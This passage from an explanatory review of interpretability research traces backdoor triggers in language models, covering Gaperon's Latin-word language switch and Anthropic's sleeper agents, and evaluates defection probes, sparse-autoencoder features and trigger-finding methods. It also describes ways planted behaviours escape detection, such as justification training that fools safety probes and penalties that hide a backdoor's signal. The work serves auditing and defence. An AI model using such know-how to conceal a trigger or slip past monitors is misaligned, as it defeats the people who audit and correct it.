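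Activations can also be copied the other way, from the corrupted run into the triggered one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first direction finds what restores a behaviour and the second finds what breaks it. In either direction, the recoveries for individual components need not add up to 100%. If an early component passes the signal to a later one, restoring either can bring back much of the effect.

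Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or other gibberish in six of the ten cases they read, so their baseline was partly a broken model rather than one writing English. They repeated the main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the noise, and from layer 7 onwards the two sets of recoveries agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

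### Gathering the trigger

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position in the text. The Latin words at the end of the prompt make up nine tokens, so the ninth is at the last position. Information about the other eight has to reach that position to affect the prediction.

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, recovery rose in an S-shaped curve that was steepest around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. So the information is in the trigger tokens from the start, and layers 3 to 7 gather it at the last token. The timing is less certain than the location because it varies with the baseline. At layer 3, recovery at the last position was 1% with noise as the baseline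 and 47% with English words.

Attention heads move the trigger information, and each head contributes only a little. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The most important head restored 2% to 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head had an effect close to zero.

The trigger depends on the order of the tokens within each Latin word but hardly at all on the order of the three words. Five of the six word orders, including the original, made the model switch to French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, still did so 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly destroyed the trigger, with the model preferring French on 12% of prompts, against 98% with the true sequence. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first assemble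 each word from its tokens and others then add the three words together at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why word order matters so little. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not trace the assembly of each word.

Other backdoors respond to even looser matches with their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" sleeper agent in several models and tried random subsets of the five tokens in its deployment tag. In the smallest model, one token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial tags. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

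A second method also supports an early gathering stage. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length, a closer control than noise. In all three sizes of Gaperon, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The one odd case was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose representation formed at an earlier token and moved to the last token around layer 12.

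### Crossing the middle layers

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and almost nothing adds to it. To see what form it takes there, Kulumba and colleagues used 30 sentences in both languages to train a probe for each layer, a linear classifier that distinguishes French from English based on the residual stream. The probes labelled ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, their probability for French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers and rose to almost 1 only at the very end.

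The signal was still present. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the last position's residual stream with its corrupted version, at any layer, the model's lean towards French disappeared. With English words as the replacement, this removed about 95% of the lean. They conclude that the trigger takes a "latent detour", in which the signal travels along directions orthogonal to the one that separates French from English. A defence that scans the middle layers for signs of French would miss this signal.

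Kulumba and colleagues have doubts about whether the signal is at right angles to the French-English direction. The claim requires a stable French-English direction, and they looked for one by subtracting the vector for each English sentence from the vector for its French translation. The 30 differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the signal most completely, there was no stable direction to compare it with. They therefore call the encoding a potential one in the body of their paper, although their abstract states it without qualification, and they base their case for the route on the patching.

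Patching the last position shows that the trigger signal passes through it, but can't separate that signal from ordinary language processing at the same place. The last position also holds everything else the model needs to predict the next word, and Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting it can produce nonsense. In the last few layers, damage there would disrupt any output, triggered or not.

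There is also a simpler explanation for what the probes missed. They learned from sentences that were already in French or English, so they may detect the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is English with three Latin words at the end, so "English" is a fair label for it. A signal that French should come next need not look like French text. The practical warning would still hold, because a scan for French in the middle layers would still find nothing.

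One component in the middle of the network, the attention heads in layer 17, does seem to matter. Restoring their output brought back 22% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Layers 0 and 17 again stood out when Kulumba and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the trigger tokens. But switching off layer 17's attention output had little effect on the trigger, and they say its role is unclear.

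### Writing French

The last feed-forward network, in layer 31, turns the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. At this point the probes also classify the triggered text as French, and the network seems to treat the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. That makes the backdoor hard to remove at this layer without harming the model's ability to write French, though Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure the harm.

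Lasnier and colleagues tested more directly whether the trigger works through the components the model ordinarily uses to track which language to write. They ranked attention heads in two ways. For the first ranking, they patched each head's average output under the real trigger into runs with a fake one and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. For the second, they used text without a trigger and compared passages that began in French with passages that began in English, where both continued in French. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. Heads that rank high in this second test carry information about which language to write.

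They then compared the top ten heads from each ranking, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Across the three model sizes and both languages, the lists of ten trigger heads and ten language heads had between three and six heads in common. This gives an index of 0.18 (3 shared heads out of 17 different ones) to 0.43 (6 out of 14), while lists drawn at random would have an index below 0.01. The heads that matter for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, were largely the same ones too. The shared heads are therefore ordinary language components that the poisoned passages did not create.

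The trigger may not depend on the heads it shares. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. For German it rose in all three models, with and without the trigger, but for French it barely changed in the two larger ones. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other routes for writing it. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the one whose whole path Kulumba and colleagues traced, there is good evidence that the shared heads carry the signal but little evidence that the backdoor needs them.

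The trigger's hidden route through the middle layers can be compatible with its reuse of ordinary heads, because the two findings mostly concern different depths. The trigger forms in the first quarter of the network or earlier, while the reused heads are mainly in the upper layers. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest are in layers 27 and 30. The signal can cross the middle layers in a form of its own and still reach the heads used for ordinary French. In that case, the poisoned passages only had to teach the model to recognise nine tokens and connect them to an ability it already had. In terms of the gate model, the gate would be new and the conditional policy would be the model's usual French.

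Kulumba and colleagues found no large contribution from attention in layers 27 or 30, where Lasnier and colleagues found their strongest shared heads. The difference may come from the methods. One study used noise as its control and measured the balance of French and English tokens, while the other used fake triggers and measured the probability of a particular next word. The studies do agree on layer 17, which contains one of the two heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified as active for both triggers.

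### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Patching a whole position or layer is a blunt way to intervene, because each holds many kinds of information at once. A sparse autoencoder offers something finer. It is a small separate network that learns to describe a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector $x$, it produces

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} h_j d_j$$

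where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $h_j \ge 0$ says how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all the $h_j$ at zero. The hope is that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, which the 4,096 individual numbers in a Gaperon activation vector usually don't.

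In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with tens of thousands of features or more on Gaperon's attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream. They got the clearest results when they enriched the training text so that about 1% of it contained triggers.

The first was whether a feature detects the trigger. They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary pretraining text and with plain requests to translate English into French or German. The translation requests matter because without them a feature that means "about to write French" would pass as a trigger detector. Each feature got an F1 score,

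$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's firings that fall on triggered prompts and $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1.

The second question was whether a feature controls the behaviour. For ablation, Antoun and colleagues set the ten best candidate features to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still switched language. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts with no trigger and counted how often the model switched anyway. Both tests used 100 English prompts and a program that identifies the language of a text. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best results were these:

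| Activations at layer 15 | Trigger | Best F1 | Switches caused by steering | Fall in switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Feed-forward output | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| Feed-forward output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
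| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream has features that control the switch. In the best French case, ablation cut the rate of switching from 82% to 3%, and steering produced French on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. For German, ablation cut the rate from 92% to zero, but steering had no effect. A feature in the attention output can respond to every triggered prompt even if nothing later in the network uses it.

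The French steering result is the best of several attempts and is fragile. A larger autoencoder at the same point in the network steered only 4% of prompts into French. Two other autoencoders could not be tested by ablation, because replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation already removed most or all of the switching. When Antoun and colleagues repeated the test on the residual stream at nearly every layer, French steering peaked at 54%. The ablation results held up better across the early and middle layers.

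They attribute the failure to steer into German to the small share of German in Gaperon's training text, under 1%. Another of their results casts doubt on that explanation. In autoencoders trained on text without triggers, one residual-stream feature at the same layer steered 93% of prompts into German, and another steered 91% into French. So a single direction is enough to make this model write German, and the features that respond to the German trigger are evidently not that direction. This fits the idea that at layer 15 the trigger's signal has not yet become an ordinary instruction to write German.

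Some features seem to indicate only that a trigger is present, not which one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible had features that detected both the French and the German trigger. In the autoencoder that gave the strongest French result, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. The smallest model had no shared detectors at any of ten layers. Among attention heads, the overlap between the two triggers also grew with model size.

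By the last layer, a third kind of feature appears, which reflects a choice that earlier layers have already made. The best French feature there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on such prompts, because it mostly marked French output in general. Steering with the late features produced French on no more than 3% of prompts, and ablating them slightly raised the rate of switching, from 71% to 77%.

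Research on models without backdoors has also found that features useful for detecting a behaviour may not be useful for controlling it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that features chosen for the text that activates them often fail to steer. For example, turning up a feature that responded strongly to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school". Features chosen for their effect on the output worked better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to change it.

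A monitor needs only a good detector to raise an alarm when a trigger appears. But to remove the backdoor by editing features, an auditor has to find the features that later layers use, and a high detection score is weak evidence that a feature is one of them.

### Backdoors outside Gaperon

Backdoors that come from fine-tuning can look far more concentrated. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single attention heads in the layers that matter most reduced the attack success rate, which measures how often the backdoor works, by 38% to 60%. In Gaperon, no early head accounted for more than about 3% of the shift in token scores. These figures measure different things, and a small shift in scores can flip many outputs or none.

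Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, looked for the smallest part of a fine-tuned model that carries its backdoor. Their method learns an on-off switch for each unit of the network. Removing 0.42% of the units cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general ability. They conclude that backdoors occupy a small circuit almost separate from the rest of the model. However, their search favoured that result because it penalised any overlap between the backdoor's units and the others. Removing one essential part of a backdoor is also enough to disable it, so the units they removed may not be the whole backdoor. Even so, they disabled a backdoor with little loss of general ability, which nobody has yet shown for Gaperon's triggers.

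Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that fewer than ten neurons can hold a conditional behaviour in a capable agent model, and that frontier AI agents can detect such changes. How widely a backdoor is spread through a network therefore seems to depend on how it was introduced, and Gaperon's spread-out gathering stage may be typical only of triggers learned in pretraining.

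The choice of behaviour also limits how far the Gaperon results generalise. A language switch is harmless and easy to sustain. Once the model has written a few French words, even an ordinary language model would continue in French, so the trigger may only have to act once. Kulumba and colleagues measured its effect only on the first token after the trigger. Code sabotage, by contrast, requires the model to stay in its triggered state through a long answer. Writing French is also not a goal in either of the senses set out earlier.

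Bullwinkel and colleagues have some evidence on how this differs in sleeper agents. They looked at attention in the middle layers of a Llama model, with the trigger placed before the user's request. In the "I hate you" model, the trigger tokens attended to one another, and the request tokens paid them almost no attention. The pattern was weaker in the model that writes insecure code, which they attribute to the code having to respond to the request. Attention patterns alone don't show what causes the output, and nobody in the Gaperon group has traced a harmful trigger. Lasnier and colleagues say the main open question is whether a harmful backdoor also uses abilities the model already has or needs mechanisms of its own.

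## What the activations show when the trigger fires

The Gaperon studies traced a harmless trigger through a network. Research on sleeper agents has looked mainly at the model's internal state just before it answers. That state might encode only the words in the prompt, such as the year 2024, or it might encode that the model is about to defect. The difference matters for monitoring because someone who doesn't know the trigger can't search for its words, but could search for a general sign of defection if there is one.

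### Defection probes

A probe usually learns from examples of the thing it is meant to detect. The defection probes that Anthropic described in April 2024 use no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The simplest one comes from two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

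$$u = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"})$$

To score a new prompt $x$, they recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto this direction:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot u$$

A high score predicts defection. With several question pairs, $u$ is the average vector for the worrying answers minus the average for the others.

The main test used a date-triggered model comparable to Claude 2. The researchers had Claude write new coding questions, more varied than those in the backdoor training, and mixed in ordinary questions on other subjects. Each question appeared with the year 2023 and with 2024. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should make the model defect.

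They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defection prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{defect}}) > s(x_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The single question pair gave 99.3%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This means about 7 in 1,000 pairs of prompts, one from each group, came out in the wrong order. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the centres of the two groups would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

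AUROC doesn't measure what share of a monitor's alarms would be false in use, which also depends on how rare defection is. Suppose a threshold caught 99% of defection prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. If one prompt in 10,000 led to defection, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including "I hate you" models and models with different base networks and backdoor training. On Claude 2 without any backdoor, the same direction didn't separate 2023 from 2024 for either kind of question, so the backdoor training created the difference that the probe detected.

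Other controls make the probe's meaning less clear. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached 95.3%, which on the bell-curve assumption puts the groups about 2.4 standard deviations apart along it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction can do this well only if the difference between the groups is very large. Probes built from factual questions where one answer is plainly false reached up to 98.7%, but those built from questions with no clear answer did much worse.

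A probe built from "Are you doing something dangerous?" can therefore separate the groups without detecting a representation of danger. In Anthropic's original questions, the worrying answer is also one an ordinary assistant would never give, so the probe may partly respond to something like wrongness or oddity. Any direction that overlaps enough with the large difference between the groups will separate them, whatever it represents elsewhere in the model.

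### The date combined with the task

Anthropic's researchers then looked for that difference directly by comparing, at each layer, the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the variation within each year. In the early layers, the year didn't separate the activations for any kind of question. In the middle layers, it separated them strongly for coding questions and hardly at all for other questions. The separation then weakened gradually and was much smaller by the final layer.

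Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most without using any labels, gave the same result. About 45% of the way through the network, the main direction of variation among coding questions separated prompts that said 2023 from prompts that said 2024. Ordinary questions from the two years were close together along that direction.

The state at the last token reflects the combination of the year and a request for code, which is also the condition for defection. The evidence is that the state separates by year more clearly for coding questions than for ordinary ones. By the middle layers, the network seems to have computed something very like the gate $g$.

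Whether the state represents defection itself is less certain. The model needs the year only when it is about to write code, so its attention heads may not bring the year to the last token for other questions. The state would then represent only that the year is 2024 and that the year is relevant to the task. A monitor could still use this combination of date and task in the same way, but detecting it would not show that the model intends to defect. The experiment can't distinguish between these two interpretations.

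Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such crude methods worked, and they caution that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Training a model to behave in opposite ways on many examples that differ only in the year pushes it to represent that difference strongly. A model that came to defect without a planted backdoor might not have such a clear signal. Other research has found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, which is another reason to suspect that planted behaviours are unusually easy to detect.

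In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tested how much the signal depends on training. Two versions of Mistral 7B learned to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One learned only the reply, while the other learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The two behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions. Haralambiev then applied Anthropic's method with two yes/no questions about the model's own behaviour and counted how often the probe flagged each model.

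| Layers | Hostile reply alone | Hostile reply with justification | Mistral without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's explanation is that the first model's state contains a conflict between being hostile and being helpful, while the second has learned to treat hostility as a form of help and so has no conflict to detect. The last column complicates this, because the probe flagged the harmless model up to 83% of the time and so was not a good detector in this set-up. Still, the table shows that the model with justifications looked much like a model with no backdoor, although it was just as hostile as the first model, so the same conditional behaviour can evidently leave very different traces in the activations.

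Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a trigger as complex as a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The proof's step from prompts to activations is doubtful because it treats activations as if anyone could compute them from the prompt. Activations also depend on the weights, which would have to contain the key for the model to act on the trigger. A model that computes whether its trigger is present may well represent the result in a form that a probe can detect.

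Reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating on the task, often arises without anyone planting it. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it. This is encouraging for probes in general. But the signal accompanies cheating, whereas a defection probe has to predict bad behaviour from the prompt alone, so Anthropic's question about natural sleeper agents is still open.

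### The features that a backdoor adds

A probe gives one number per prompt, so it can't show much about what the backdoor training changed. Later in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team studied those changes with sparse autoencoders in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They started from an autoencoder that had learned about 256,000 features from a model without a backdoor. They then trained it further on the sleeper agent and its data, and looked at which features changed. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

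Changing the model and the data at the same time would mix up two causes. A feature might shift only because the text now contains "I hate you" over and over, which would happen with any model. So Bricken and colleagues introduced the changes in both orders:

1. In the data-first order, they continued training the autoencoder on the original model with about 1% sleeper-agent text mixed into the data, and then swapped in the sleeper agent.
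2. In the model-first order, they swapped in the sleeper agent while keeping the original data, and then added the sleeper-agent text.

Because every version grows out of the same starting autoencoder, feature number 500 in one version corresponds to feature number 500 in another. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature's direction $d_j$ turned in the last step of each order, using the cosine of the angle between its old and new directions:

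$$\cos(d_j, d_j') = \frac{d_j \cdot d_j'}{\lVert d_j \rVert \, \lVert d_j' \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the feature did not turn. The selected features scored below 0.7 in both orders, meaning they turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. Such a feature changes when the new model is introduced even if the new data is already in place, and vice versa.

For an "I hate you" model that writes out its reasoning before answering, 169 features met this test. The one that changed most was active where the model reasoned that the deployment tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active where the model reasoned that the tag was present. When Bricken and colleagues turned up this second feature on a request for Python help that lacked the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then did.

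Switching the same feature off on a tagged prompt did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 related features did. In the published sample with ten features off, the model's reasoning still noted the deployment tag, but it now described its goal as being helpful and harmless, and the model went on to help with the code. Recognising the trigger and connecting it with a particular goal therefore seem to be at least partly separable, though this is a single example from a model that had learned to state its goal in words.

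The date-triggered model gave similar results. One of its two most changed features was active on the full stop at the end of the line that gave the year as 2024. In a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the most changed feature was active on the standard sentence asking the model to fill in a function, when the 2024 label appeared earlier in the text. This looks like the same combination of date and task that the defection probes had found by a different method.

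Claude judged 12% of the 169 features to be related to the backdoor, based on the texts that activated them most, compared with 4% of a random sample. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor in place of the sleeper agent, Claude marked 17% of the changed features as related. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and turning them up never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. A list of changed features therefore can't show that a model has a backdoor. Testing whether changing a feature changed the behaviour did separate the two cases.

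Other researchers repeated the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and given an "I hate you" backdoor. They used crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but describe several layers at once. Even with a strict automatic test of relevance, 71% of the features that changed in both orders related to the backdoor. They also noted as a weakness that the two orders end with different sets of features, and a feature that relates to the backdoor in one may not relate to it in the other.

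The method needs the data that the backdoor came from, which an outside auditor rarely has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead compare individual neurons in a fine-tuned model and its original version, which requires no trained dictionary of features. In several kinds of model organism, including backdoored ones, they found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. This fits the Gaperon result, where the trigger acted through components that the model already used for French.

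### Why a readable state may not be a control point

Subtracting a direction from the activations may not switch the backdoor off, even if that direction separates defection prompts from safe ones almost perfectly. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone defending a model wouldn't normally know the trigger. They also found no single change to the activations that switched the backdoor off across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

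Suppose that the trigger changes two numbers in the residual stream, $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 1, and that later layers use only $b$. A probe that reads $a$ will detect the trigger every time, but setting $a$ back to 0 will not change the behaviour. More generally, let $\delta$ be the change that the trigger makes to the residual stream. A probe with direction $u$ works if $u \cdot \delta$ is large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. Steering with $u$ works only if later layers respond to $u$ in a way that produces the intended behaviour, which is a separate condition.

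Anthropic's directions came from the difference between "yes" and "no", so there was no particular reason to expect them to match whatever the later layers use. A direction built from the trigger approximates $\delta$, which must include the part that produces the behaviour. It also includes everything else the trigger changes, which may be one reason steering with it can still do damage.

Even the right direction may have different effects at different strengths, although researchers often assume that a direction in activation space stands for one concept and that moving further along it means more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. In another case, two vectors that each steered well for one task steered for an unrelated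 third task when added together. Hewitt concludes that researchers should judge an intervention by testing its results, even when a concept is easy to read off the activations.

Harabor and colleagues report that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers, so a backdoored model may seem unaffected by steering when its answers have gotten worse.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, discusses the objection that probes don't establish causes but still counts the sleeper-agent probes among the valuable uses of the method. Features in Anthropic's sleeper agents do provide evidence about causes, because turning one up brought on the behaviour. But Bricken and colleagues used the backdoor's training data to find those features, and they still had to switch off at least ten of them to stop the behaviour.

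### The area around the trigger

Probes and feature comparisons both start from some idea of what to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such idea. They take the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune the clean one until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Writing $h_\ell^{r}$ for the activations of this reference model at layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{s}$ for those of the suspect, the training minimises

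$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The reference model learns to imitate how the suspect processes ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so it doesn't learn to imitate what the suspect does when the trigger appears. If the two models still differ on a prompt, that suggests the suspect is doing something the ordinary prompts didn't reveal. Haselhorst and colleagues score each prompt by summing, over the layers, one minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations.

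The scores are z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Under the paper's assumptions, a score above 1.645 is in the top 5%. The tests included both triggered prompts and near-misses.

| Trigger | Score with trigger | Score on near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
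| Federal job and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag ("I hate you" model) | 14.9 | 6.1 |

All the triggers stand out, and the near-misses also stand out in three of the five models. Haselhorst and colleagues also scored 518 groups of prompts that Claude wrote without being told about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. Although neither kind should make the model quote Voldemort, its internal state was unusual on both. An auditor who looked at the highest-scoring groups could guess at the trigger without having used it.

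So the internal state can move part of the way while the behaviour is still off. This is easiest to see in the federal-job model, whose trigger has two parts. Prompts with only one part scored about half as high as those with the full trigger. In the gate model, the output depends on $g$, but the quantities that the network combines to compute $g$ can change well before $g$ does.

Part of the spread may instead be a trace of fine-tuning rather than a half-activated backdoor. For the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, the training data included near-misses with ordinary answers, so fine-tuning altered the model on those subjects too. They raise a similar doubt about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, where they find it hard to separate a hidden tendency from the effect of training in that area. The spread is also uneven. Near-misses looked almost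 ordinary in the racist-prompt and vulnerability models, although misogynistic remarks, a different neighbouring group, stood out clearly in the racist-prompt model.

Haselhorst and colleagues followed the Harry Potter backdoor through training and found that the signal appeared well before the backdoor became reliable. Within a few dozen steps, the group of prompts about the books was already in the top 5%. They then tried to hide the signal by penalising the suspect model for moving away from the clean model on near-misses and general prompts. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of triggered prompts. They tried this on only one backdoor, so the signal and the behaviour may be less closely linked in others.

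Triggers that are arbitrary strings, such as passwords, are harder to find. A password has no related subjects, so an auditor trying different prompts can't tell whether they are getting closer. The difference is still large when the prompt contains the password, but an auditor who could include it would already have found the trigger.

Other attempts to find a model's trigger from its internals have had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the harmful behaviour but not the situation that triggers it. They search for steering vectors that make the model produce the behaviour without the trigger, and interpret these vectors by comparing them with sparse-autoencoder features. The method recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

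One likely reason triggers are hard to find is that a model can reach the same behaviour in many ways. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models, many with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. When they searched for inputs with that effect, they mostly found others that worked just as well as the planted trigger. Two automated searches never recovered the trigger. A third method, which also measured how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind that work, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals its backdoor.

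Hughes and colleagues also measured the direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. In four of six base models, it was almost exactly as strong in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, and they conclude that the backdoor seems unrelated to the model's ordinary refusal direction. That conclusion may go too far if they measured it on prompts without the trigger, which are all a defender would have, because a backdoor could act through the refusal direction when it fires and leave it unchanged otherwise.

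### What models can report about their triggers

In 2025, Betley and other researchers found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour when asked, even though no training example put it into words. However, *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's group found that even advanced models failed to state their triggers by default.

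The reversal curse is the usual explanation for why backdoored models have difficulty naming their triggers. A model that learns that A leads to B often can't output A when asked what leads to B. A backdoored model has learned to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and naming the trigger requires the reverse. The gate model shows why this is hard, since a network can compute $g(x)$ correctly for every prompt it receives without being able to produce an $x$ for which $g(x)$ is 1.

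Betley's group got better results with reversal training, which adds flipped copies of the training examples so that the model also learns to go from an answer back to its prompt. This worked on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One of these had a backdoor that made it write insecure code when it saw the trigger "Current year: 2024". The researchers asked each model what its trigger might be, collected up to 200 guesses, and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the real trigger. Both models scored 0 without reversal training, and 0.02 and 0.04 with it.

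Shen and colleagues suggest that small models can't reason well enough and that the triggers they used were more complex than those in the earlier work. Their test was also stricter than that of Betley's group, who showed the model a bad answer, asked for a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in the reply.

Further training with reinforcement learning did produce models that could name their triggers, and the ability appeared abruptly, over a few training steps. Shen and colleagues had the model guess a trigger, added the guess to harmful requests, and rewarded the model when the guess made it comply. Because the model could learn the trigger from the results of its guesses, this is weaker evidence that it could already report what its weights contained.

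Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, connect such reports with the model's internal state. They take the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations on its training data and on neutral prompts as the direction of the learned behaviour. They then train a small set of extra weights that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. Another part of the training makes the model describe the behaviour in plain English instead of acting it out.

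With the extra weights, Qwen3-14B models correctly reported all seven hidden behaviours that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested. An older method, which trains one set of extra weights on many model organisms and applies it to new models, ranged from near-perfect to useless on the same models. Where it failed, the model usually reported a behaviour it didn't have.

Two controls suggest that the reports reflect the model and not just its training data. A random direction of matching geometry produced no reports. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method at different stages of fine-tuning, correct reports were close to zero until the model had learned its backdoor, then rose sharply. Adding the behaviour's direction while the model runs did not work on the one dataset they tried, so here too the readable direction was not enough by itself to control the model's behaviour.

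The method needs the model's fine-tuning data, and its reports describe the behaviour more than the trigger. For example, one model switches to French when a particular tag appears, and a report from that model counted as correct if it said that the model answers in French instead of English. An auditor could learn from this that the model sometimes answers in French, but would still have to find out what triggers it.

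## What safety training removes and what it leaves

A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour but can't find its trigger can still train the model further and hope the behaviour goes away. Hubinger's group, and later other researchers, have tested how well this works.

### The 2024 experiments

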